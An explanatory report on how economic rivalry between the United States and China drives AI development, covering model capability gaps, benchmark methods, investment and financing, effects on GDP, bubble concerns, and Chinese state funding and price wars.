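# Economic competition between China and the United States as a driver of AI development and deployment

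## The two economies and the claim that their rivalry drives AI

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies, and their companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many people who follow the subject believe that competition between the two countries makes each develop AI faster, and with less care, than it would alone. That belief has reached policy. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, argued that "every month counts" when the US lead over China is only six to nine months. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also publishes on AI risk, quoted his remark in late 2026.

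### What the companies build and sell

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In late 2026, the American ones come mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The strongest Chinese models are Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Qwen from the e-commerce group Alibaba, and those from DeepSeek.

A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the developer runs the model over huge quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights to improve its output. A later stage, post-training, fits the model for particular work such as writing code. Training and running a model both need compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers, then pays a smaller amount each time someone uses it.

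Developers seldom publish their training costs. DeepSeek claimed a cost of about $6 million for the model that made it widely known in January 2025, when American companies were spending tens of millions, according to 80,000 Hours. DeepSeek's figure covered the final training run but not the earlier research.

Prices for using a model are easier to find. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. In June 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million tokens of output from its V4 model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The final bill can differ from what these prices suggest, because Chinese models tend to use more tokens on the same job. The article cites a comparison by Du Zheng of Georgia Tech and coauthors in which a DeepSeek model needed 23 times as many tokens as its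 OpenAI rival for roughly the same result. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that the cost of finished tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price.

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone may download, run and modify them. Most American frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models. Running an open-weight model is harder than downloading it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* noted in September 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which takes up about 1.5 terabytes, needs a cluster of specialised chips to serve many users.

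Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular use by firms, public bodies and households. It matters here because AI may be a general-purpose technology like electricity, which raised productivity in many industries once they reorganised around it. A country could lead in building such a technology but trail in using it.

### Two differently built economies

Rounded World Bank data for 2024 show how far the two economies differ. Output means gross domestic product, and investment means spending on lasting assets such as factories, housing and equipment.

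| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, share of output | 10% | 25% |
| Services, share of output | 80% | 57% |
| Household consumption, share of output | 68% | 40% |
| Investment, share of output | 22% | 41% |
| Output per head, market exchange rates | $86,000 | $13,000 |
| Output per head, adjusted for local prices | $86,000 | $27,000 |

China's total output is roughly two-thirds of America's at market exchange rates, yet its factories add about one and a half times as much value. Its households buy a much smaller share of what the country makes, so Chinese producers depend more on exports and domestic investment. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* of November 2026, describes a limp Chinese economy in which consumption is weak, unemployment is high and manufactured exports are about the only thing that has gone well this year. Incomes are higher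 in the United States, so an hour of office work costs an American employer far more than a Chinese one, and the American employer gains far more from using AI that can do the work.

American technology companies get their money mainly from share sales, venture capital funds and, for the largest, their own profits. Wang counts a dozen American companies worth more than a trillion dollars and no Chinese ones. In China, banks largely owned by the state supply most business finance, and companies also receive investment from both public and private funds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April about a new $138 billion national venture capital guidance fund that has robotics as a key target (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). American companies have much more to spend. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, whereas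 Microsoft's capital expenditure on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

China's AI developers are also divided by how they fund their work. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can fund AI with revenue from shopping, games and advertising. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and must keep releasing new models to raise their next round of funding, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

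The two governments also work differently. Beijing sets national priorities, most recently in its "AI Plus" initiative for bringing AI into manufacturing, health care, education and public services, and local governments do much of the spending. Chan told Congress that some local governments have set up laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots. Wang calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society". China builds quickly, and has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. The United States protects inventors and their wealth. Chinese entrepreneurs cannot take such protection for granted after the regulatory campaign that Beijing began in 2020 against Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, and others.

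These labels leave out a lot. The US government also intervenes, through export controls (rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it) and sometimes more abruptly. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

Analysts often reduce the rivalry to two bets. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an American bet that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and a Chinese bet that wide adoption and integrating AI into physical systems will matter more. Chan draws nearly the same contrast but notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building artificial general intelligence, and that the American companies Waymo and Tesla lead the world in self-driving technology.

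### How far apart the best models are

The capability gap is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on the same tests. To estimate it, analysts take a leading Chinese model, find the American model that first reached the same level, and count the months between the two. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two to about ten months, and most fall between four and nine.

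CAISI's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in May, shows how such an estimate comes about. The agency tested the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields from cybersecurity to mathematics. It then fitted a formula from educational testing. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

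where σ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half when ability equals difficulty. The fit places all the models on a single scale, on which 200 more points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so the American model had about twelve times the odds. The closest American match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

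DeepSeek's report on the same model, using benchmarks the company selected, implies a gap of about two months. Part of the reason is that developers can prepare for public tests but not for tests whose questions are kept secret. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to the Hindustan Times. There are exceptions. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed by a year on one private test of common sense but beat a two-month-old OpenAI model on a new test of office work that it could not have trained for. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found that developers' reported scores were about five percentage points higher on average than independent ones, with no statistically significant difference between Chinese and American developers.

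Some of the lower estimates measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Tom's Hardware reported that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate for open models, reached 4.4 months in September. Mozilla compared the length of task that models can complete half the time. Chinese companies make most of the best open models, so these estimates give some indication of China's position, though they would exclude a closed Chinese model. The six-to-seven-month lag in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies only to cybersecurity.

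Percentage gaps in test scores cause more confusion. Stanford University's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3% on LiveBench, a general benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). A small gap may still represent many months of work if the test has become too easy to separate the leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests and had recently changed its mix.

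The size of the gap also depends on the date, because it jumps with every major release. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Sources disagree on whether the gap is growing. CAISI's data suggest that the American lead is widening, whereas the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly steady over the same period, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. A fixed set of tests is also a poor guide to a trend. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was created.

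Secret tests and test suites chosen in advance deserve more weight than developers' own selections, even when the examiner, like CAISI, works for one of the two governments. That favours the upper half of the range. The estimates from November 2026 also fall there: 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, Wang six to nine, and Tom's Hardware up to nine if new limits on chips and on copying from American models take hold. All of these estimates describe China's position while its developers can still learn from American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) emphasises that this differs from what those developers could do unaided.

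### Three contests that share a name

"US–China competition" covers at least three contests, and evidence about one of them may be worth little for the others.

AI firms compete with other firms in their own country. OpenAI's nearest rivals, Anthropic and Google, are also based in California. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies at the frontier and dozens of Chinese contenders. The Business Times reports that China's home market has more than 1,100 large language models and that their makers are in a price war. A Chinese company may cut prices because of a domestic competitor, even if the cut looks aimed at American firms.

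Firms also compete across the border. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 in July at prices well below those of competing American models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the American companies were "clearly worried", though Mozilla has reasons to promote open models. Some American customers do switch to Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, as Chan noted.

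Finally, the two states compete for military strength, economic weight and influence over other countries. Their interests can conflict with those of their own companies, so it is misleading to treat "China" or "America" as a single competitor. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, wants to sell more of them to China, but the US government restricts the sales. The Chinese government told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying an Nvidia chip that the US government had approved, in order to protect China's chipmakers, even though the AI companies were short of chips (80,000 Hours describes both cases).

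### The claim in five premises

The common claim that economic rivalry drives AI forward while compromising safety contains five premises, and a person may accept some and reject the rest.

1. The two economies have different structures, and these give companies, investors and officials different incentives to build AI and to adopt it.

2. Each country's conduct raises the other's incentive. A new model, a price cut or an export restriction on one side leads firms or officials on the other to do more than they had planned.

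3. The added incentive speeds up development, so that more capable models arrive sooner than they would have done without the foreign rival. Competition among firms within one country could also produce speed, and the premise concerns only what the rivalry between the countries adds to it.

4. Developers and governments buy part of the speed with safety. They drop or shorten a test, a safeguard or a delay that they would have kept if they had no rival.

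5. Neither side can slow down alone, because the other would carry on and overtake it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a qualified form of this view: he argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, in a passage that opens Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

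## Why American firms and investors pay for frontier models

American companies are spending record sums on AI. Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips). Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that this was 84% more than a year earlier. Much of the money comes from the companies' older businesses and the rest from investors and lenders, and all of these funders expect to recover it from customers.

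### Where the money comes from

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are already paying to train a more expensive model while the current one is earning money. Investors cover the shortfall by buying shares. The share price reflects profits many years away, and if the company prospers, investors can sell to later investors or on the stock market. If it fails, they lose only what they invested, which makes a small chance of a huge gain attractive. Private investment is $285.9 billion in American AI and $12.4 billion in Chinese AI, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures exclude state money, which matters more in China. American markets also attract foreign savings. Residents of mainland China and Hong Kong own more than $750 billion of American shares of all kinds, according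 to Reuters' *Ahead of Trump, Xi meeting, investors play both sides of AI divide*.

Valuations of private companies are less certain than they look. Analysts multiply the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, so a few optimistic buyers can set the value of the whole company. In April, GMT Eight's *Global AI Investment* (2026) put OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but it had not completed a sale at that price. Anthropic's shares have since gained a public market price. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November and raised $91 billion, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

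The large cloud companies, which rent out computing power, started from a stronger position because they could pay for data centres from their existing earnings in advertising, online shopping and software, without having to persuade new investors. The table shows their planned spending for 2026, which Fitzgerald collected from their October results, alongside the third-quarter cloud revenues in IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026).

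| | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Cloud revenue, third quarter | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $33.2 billion (Azure) | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | – | – |

The spending figures are the companies' own forecasts. The revenue figures also come from the companies and are unaudited, because auditors give a full opinion only on annual accounts.

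Existing earnings are starting to run short. Free cash flow, the cash a business has left after paying for its investments, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year for the four companies together, by Fitzgerald's count. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. So the cloud companies now borrow as well. Five American technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's thinks the American companies' cash reserves can absorb the elevated spending for 12 to 24 months without serious harm to their credit. Stopping early would be hard because the companies have already committed to future purchases, $924 billion of them at Google alone.

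### What customers pay for

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks American AI has probably taken the form of consumer apps and business software because that is where the near-term profits are (Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*). American companies have paid for software by subscription for years, and many already rent computing from the firms that now sell them AI. Amazon told investors that customers who spend on AI also buy more of its ordinary cloud services. Some of this demand is very concentrated, as Google says about 75 customers of its business AI service each used at least 10 trillion tokens in the past twelve months.

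The kind of work that models are used for also matters. According to *中美AI發展的路徑不同*, an etnet opinion column that does not identify its dataset, 58% of the tokens that Americans buy through public interfaces go to programming and business automation, whereas 55% of those bought in China go to short videos, serials and other visual content.

High American wages make office automation valuable, and they also make it worth paying more for a better model. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 office tasks, and an employee needs an hour to repair each failure. A cheap model fails 100 times and an expensive one 50 times. If the employee's time costs $60 an hour, the better model saves $3,000, so the company should be willing to pay up to that much extra for it. At $10 an hour, the saving is $500. The ratio between these wages is about the same as the ratio of American to Chinese output per head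 at market exchange rates. An American bank can therefore have good reason to pay many times the per-token price of a Chinese model, even when a Chinese bank would not.

The model developers' revenues fit this account, though they are less certain than those of the cloud companies. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. Reuters reported in August, from a single unnamed source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Annual recurring revenue projects current sales over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds actual revenue over the past twelve months. The consultancy Rhodium Group estimates that the figure for all Chinese model developers together is about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic (World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*). Duane Kuang of Qiming Venture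 Partners, a venture capital firm, said in November that Chinese developers have lower valuations because of this difference in business results, not because of the quality of their models (The Standard's *China's AI capabilities currently very close to that of the US*).

### The arithmetic of the bet

The logic of spending so much on an uncertain result is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that $200 billion buys a company a chance *p* of a prize worth *V* today. On average the outlay pays if

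*p* × *V* > $200 billion.

A 10% chance of a $3 trillion prize is worth $300 billion, which justifies a $200 billion outlay even though the bet will probably fail. The break-even chance is just under 7%, so a 5% chance, worth $150 billion, would lose money on average. If the company can reach a prize of only $300 billion, a 10% chance is worth $30 billion, and it would need a better than two-in-three chance to justify the same outlay. A developer whose customers pay much lower prices is closer to this last case, however good its engineers are.

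The value of the prize also depends on when it arrives. If investors discount future money at 10% a year, $3 trillion that arrives in four years is worth about $2.05 trillion now, and a 10% chance of it is worth about $205 billion, just enough to cover the $200 billion. If the money takes ten years to arrive, the same chance is worth only $116 billion. An American developer therefore has a financial reason to hurry even if it has no rival.

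Companies that already make large profits also have a reason to invest because rivals could take those profits. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 12% in the third, and that investors fear AI is eating into it. For Google, then, the payoff from a leading model includes keeping the revenue it already has. The economist Michael Spence has made a similar argument about the contest as a whole, saying that coming third would cost far more than any losses from investing too much or inefficiently, according to South China Morning Post's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026).

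This spending is only partly a bet on machines that surpass people. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" when he presented the October results, but he was describing a cloud business with a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence by executives on Amazon's or Google's calls. A company that rents out computing power can profit whichever developer has the best model, as long as demand for computing power keeps growing. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on staying at the frontier.

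### How much more the United States spends

In November 2026 a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, argued that the usual comparison understates China's effort. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* describes the study. Analysts normally compare the capital expenditure of the major technology companies, and on that measure China will spend about one-eighth as much as the United States this year. The team instead estimated all AI-related spending within China at $220 billion, made up of $160 billion in capital expenditure and $60 billion for training and running models. That is about a quarter of the American total of $840 billion.

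Other estimates support the capital expenditure part. Rhodium puts Chinese spending on AI infrastructure at about $138.5 billion and American investment in data centres at about $800 billion. Moody's expects about $140 billion from the leading Chinese companies and more than $785 billion from six American ones, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. In both comparisons, the Chinese figure is between one-sixth and one-fifth of the American one.

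Raising the figure to a quarter is more doubtful. Developers often rent the computers they use to train and run their models. If the total already includes a cloud company's chip purchases, adding the developer's rental bill may count some of the same hardware twice. The comparison also works only if the American $840 billion includes training and running costs in the same way. A fifth is the safer figure, and it still means a very large gap in resources between developers whose best models are several months apart.

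### AI's contribution to American growth

The same team estimated that rising investment by the large cloud companies would contribute nearly 1.3 percentage points to American growth in 2026, while AI investment by all Chinese companies would add less than 0.4 points to China's. If so, American growth would depend on AI far more than Chinese growth does.

A rough calculation that counts every additional dollar of spending as American production comes close to the estimate for the United States. The four companies in the table spent about $96 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier. Over a full year, that pace would mean about $380 billion of extra spending, or about 1.2% of an economy that produces roughly $32 trillion.

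However, much of the equipment comes from abroad. When an American company buys a server for $1 million, statisticians add $1 million to investment. If the server is imported, they also subtract $1 million, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country makes itself, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the BEA, the federal bureau that compiles the national accounts. Using those accounts, the economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted. Analysts at the firm Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5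 percentage points off growth that quarter, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026).

A single quarter cannot refute an estimate for the whole year, and this quarter was unusual. Kommersant links part of the surge in imports to companies stocking up on solar components before a tariff took effect in December. Chinn's comparison also leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States. But at the start of the year, Oxford Economics forecast that AI investment would add only 0.4 percentage points to American growth, less than a third of the Chinese team's figure.

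The estimate for China depends much less on the method. Yicai Global's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China’s GDP Growth* (2026) gives about 0.3 percentage points after accounting for AI-related imports and 0.4 to 0.5 points by another method. On a comparable basis, AI may be contributing about as much to growth in China as in the United States, and the large difference in the Chinese study comes mainly from ignoring imports.

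A popular statistic about 2025 has the same problem. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that American growth in the first half of that year was only 0.1% without information-processing equipment and software. That calculation removes the investment but keeps the imports that came with it, so it makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it was. AI may also have displaced some other investment. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter, which Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blamed on data centres squeezing out home building. The Associated Press blamed high mortgage rates in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026).

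### Washington's stake in speed

Officials care about AI investment, even if its net contribution to GDP is modest, because governments and voters notice the headline growth rate. On his way to a rally in October, President Trump cited the quarterly figures as proof that the country was "doing unbelievably well", Rainey reported. Oxford Economics expects growth next year to be "increasingly reliant on a capex boom", which includes defence as well as AI (RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026)).

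Share prices are probably the stronger connection. High-income households lead American consumer spending, and the stock market had raised their wealth before AI shares began to fall, according to a wire report in HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026). If AI companies disappoint investors, these households have less reason to spend. A slower build-out would also reduce chip imports, which would soften the direct effect on GDP, but nothing similar would offset a drop in consumption because most of what these households buy is produced in the United States.

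The November elections showed how quickly politics can affect the stock market. After voters backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, which usually means a fall of 10% from a recent peak. Stanciuc (2026) connects the two events in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An administration that deliberately slowed AI would risk a similar reaction at once, while any gain in safety would be slow to appear and hard to prove. That risk gives politicians an interest in speed, but the vote also gave them a reason to restrain the industry, which limits that interest, and neither pressure depends on China.

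### Whether it is a bubble

Many investors think the spending is out of proportion to any likely return. Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 financial crisis, calls it "faith-based" and driven by the fear of missing out. Technology companies could invest up to $7 trillion in infrastructure by 2030, while forecasts of the revenue from it reach at most $3.6 trillion, according to Axios figures in Fakti.bg's *Wall Street Journal* (2026). Some of that infrastructure will still produce revenue after 2030, but much of it will not last long. Google says that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of six years. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) argues that online platforms in the internet boom could add users at almost no cost, whereas every question to an AI model costs money and the hardware ages quickly.

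The companies may also be spending too much as a group. If four companies each spend as though they had a 40% chance of winning the same prize, someone who owns shares in all four is paying for 160% of it. Some of the revenue may also come from within the industry. The European Central Bank has warned of "circular links" between AI companies that own parts of one another and promise to buy one another's products. For example, when a developer spends its investors' money on computing, the cloud company records a sale that AI users have not yet paid for.

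By late November, the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a month and a half, The Standard reported, and Nvidia's shares were 48% below their peak for the year. Worries about returns were only part of the cause, since Nvidia's longtime chief executive had also resigned that month.

Those who defend the spending point to sales. Google Cloud doubled its revenue in a year, and its operating profit rose from 24% to 36% of revenue. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". If Google's mix of assets is typical and buildings last 20 years, a year of spending at the third-quarter rate adds roughly $106 billion to the annual cost of wear and replacement. The three cloud businesses in the table were selling about $157 billion a year more than they had been twelve months before. That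 increase exceeds the added cost, but it also has to cover electricity, staff and interest, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. The demand is plainly real, but whether it will repay the investment depends on several more years of growth at close to the present rate.

Investment can speed up AI even if it is a bubble, because high share prices let developers buy more compute than sober investors would pay for. Developers are at risk when share prices fall, because raising money becomes harder and companies postpone data centres. The cloud companies said in late October that they would spend even more in 2027, but most of the fall in share prices came after that. Anthropic raised its $91 billion during the fall, one day before the Nasdaq lost its gains for the year.

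## How Chinese state finance and price competition shape AI firms

Chinese AI companies draw on a wider mix of funders than American ones do, and many of those funders want something besides a high return on their shares. City officials may want new jobs before they come up for promotion, and an internet company may want customers for its cloud service. These aims affect what the AI companies build.

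### Who pays, and what they want

Foreign investors financed China's first internet giants. They still took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018, but in only roughly 20% by 2023, according to Leia Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Tension with Washington drove many of them out, while new financial rules and Beijing's campaign against its own technology companies held back private Chinese investment. In 2024, state-owned capital made up 82% of the new money put into venture funds.

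Much of the state's money passes through government guidance funds, which invest in industries the state has chosen. At the end of 2024 these funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), more than they had received. Between 2000 and 2023, nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms. Announced fund sizes can be misleading. For example, the $138 billion national venture fund that Kyle Chan described to Congress appears to be mostly money the state hopes to attract. Leia Wang puts the fund itself at 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), with a target of attracting a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors.

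Guidance funds can formally wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but the money passes from the national fund to regional funds and then to smaller funds, usually run by private managers, and each layer adds conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want visible progress before they leave, so they often require a company to reinvest in their area. Private managers protect themselves with redemption clauses, which appear in more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals. These clauses require the company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a target, such as a stock market listing date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable and could lose a home over a missed deadline, which is a good reason to avoid research that might take eight years to pay off.

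Banks have little to gain from funding risky ventures, because a lender earns the same interest however well the borrower does. In January 2025, the Bank of China announced a plan to put 1 trillion yuan into the AI industry, from chips to applications (American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*). In practice, state and bank money leans towards hardware. Rhodium Group estimates that state funds and related institutions have supplied about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, but 47% of the investment in chips and servers, with banks adding another 14% (凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一*, 2026). Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, doubts that the government will want to fund frontier laboratories directly (TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*).

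The large internet companies pay for most of their own AI work and also own stakes in several of the start-ups. Alibaba's investment rose from 86 billion to 126 billion yuan (about $19 billion) in the year to March 2026, mainly for cloud computing and data centres, and Tencent's nearly tripled in the second quarter, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Both can recover the money indirectly by selling more cloud services or advertising. However, the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

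Venture investors also need a way to sell their shares. American rules have made a New York listing unattractive, and Beijing has made it risky to count on a foreign buyer. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots (Lin, *Forged in a Knife Fight*, 2026). The remaining options are listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 (*Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*), and Moonshot has reportedly filed confidentially to list there. DeepSeek, reportedly valued at $74 billion, is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies (China Money Network, *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue*, 2026).

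### How a national priority becomes a price war

China's central government names a priority and leaves most of the details to provinces and cities. Some national funding requires provinces to add their own money. Officials win promotion through achievements in the chosen industries, so dozens of local governments court the same kind of company at once. Lin notes that Anhui province's AI plan openly cites competition with other regions as its reason for investing.

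To attract companies, Chinese cities commonly offer compute vouchers, which typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting AI chips. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, has offered up to $1.1 million. Cities also offer free offices and loan guarantees, and poorer inland provinces such as Guizhou attract data centres with land and cheap hydroelectric power.

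Each local government counts the company it attracts as a gain and ignores the harm to companies elsewhere. Suppose customers will pay 900 million yuan a year for some service, and each supplier has fixed costs of 100 million. At most nine suppliers can cover their costs. If thirty provinces each fund one, the suppliers together lose 2.1 billion yuan a year, and each supplier has a reason to cut prices in the hope that the others will fail first. Subsidies let the losses continue longer than private investors would allow. Competition so intense that firms cut prices and profits without lasting gain is known in China as involution.

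Humanoid robots went through the early stages of this process quickly. The industry ministry named them a priority in November 2023, and more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market within two years. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that officials always proposed the same few things, and he asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

### The electric-vehicle precedent

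In 2009, Beijing began paying Chinese carmakers and drivers to switch to electric vehicles, but the policy had little success at first. In 2017 it published a plan to greatly increase its commitment to the auto industry, with a goal of 35 million vehicles of all kinds a year by 2025. Local governments had relied on land sales and property taxes. As Beijing tried to cool the property market, they scrambled to attract car factories as another source of growth, according to Oman Observer's *China is sending its world-beating auto industry into a tailspin*.

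Leia Wang writes that about 500 electric-vehicle ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and that roughly 400 of them closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. The survivors competed on price. Asia Business Daily reports that the major makers' average vehicle price fell from $31,000 to $24,000 in about three years, and that only four of 130 manufacturers made a profit. Rhodium Group's *China’s Subsidies Are Fueling “Involutionary” Competition in the Auto Sector* explains that the subsidies also moved buyers to cheaper models, because a fixed payment of 20,000 yuan takes 20% off a 100,000-yuan car but only 10% off a 200,000-yuan car. The surviving companies had very low costs, and in 2025 BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars worldwide than Tesla.

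Two CSIS figures often used to summarize this history should not be taken at face value. One is that local governments provide 80% of support, and the other is that total profits in electric vehicles fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024. The 80% is for Chinese industrial support in general, and it does not fit the money spent on electric vehicles. The Hinrich Foundation (2025) cites an estimate of $231 billion in central-government subsidies for electric vehicles from 2009 to 2023. If that was only a fifth of the total, governments at all levels spent more than $1.1 trillion, which is hard to believe. The 80% may be a share of the number of support measures, with a small city grant counted the same as a national tax exemption.

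The 33% fall in profits probably describes the whole car industry, because electric-vehicle makers had little profit to lose in 2017. Chinese carmakers' profit margin was 8% in 2017 and 4.3% in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily. If the industry's revenue grew by a quarter over that period, its total profits fell by about a third. The figure would therefore include petrol-car makers whose customers switched to electric cars, and overstate the damage that electric-vehicle makers did to one another. Data from 2025 are better evidence of a price war. Carmakers in China sold over 10% more vehicles in the first half of the year than a year earlier, but their profits for January to May fell by 12%, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025).

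### How closely AI has followed

By the middle of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total. Chinese commentators called the competition among them the "hundred-model war". In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed with their own cuts within days. In 2026 DeepSeek made permanent a 75% price cut on V4 Pro. Leia Wang credits this competition with lowering the price of access to Chinese models by more than 90%. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, since better chips and methods make models cheaper to run everywhere.

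Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, called the hundred-model war "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the finished centres stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers abandoned over 100 projects. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years, though most must have been far smaller than a model developer. There are now only a handful of leading start-ups.

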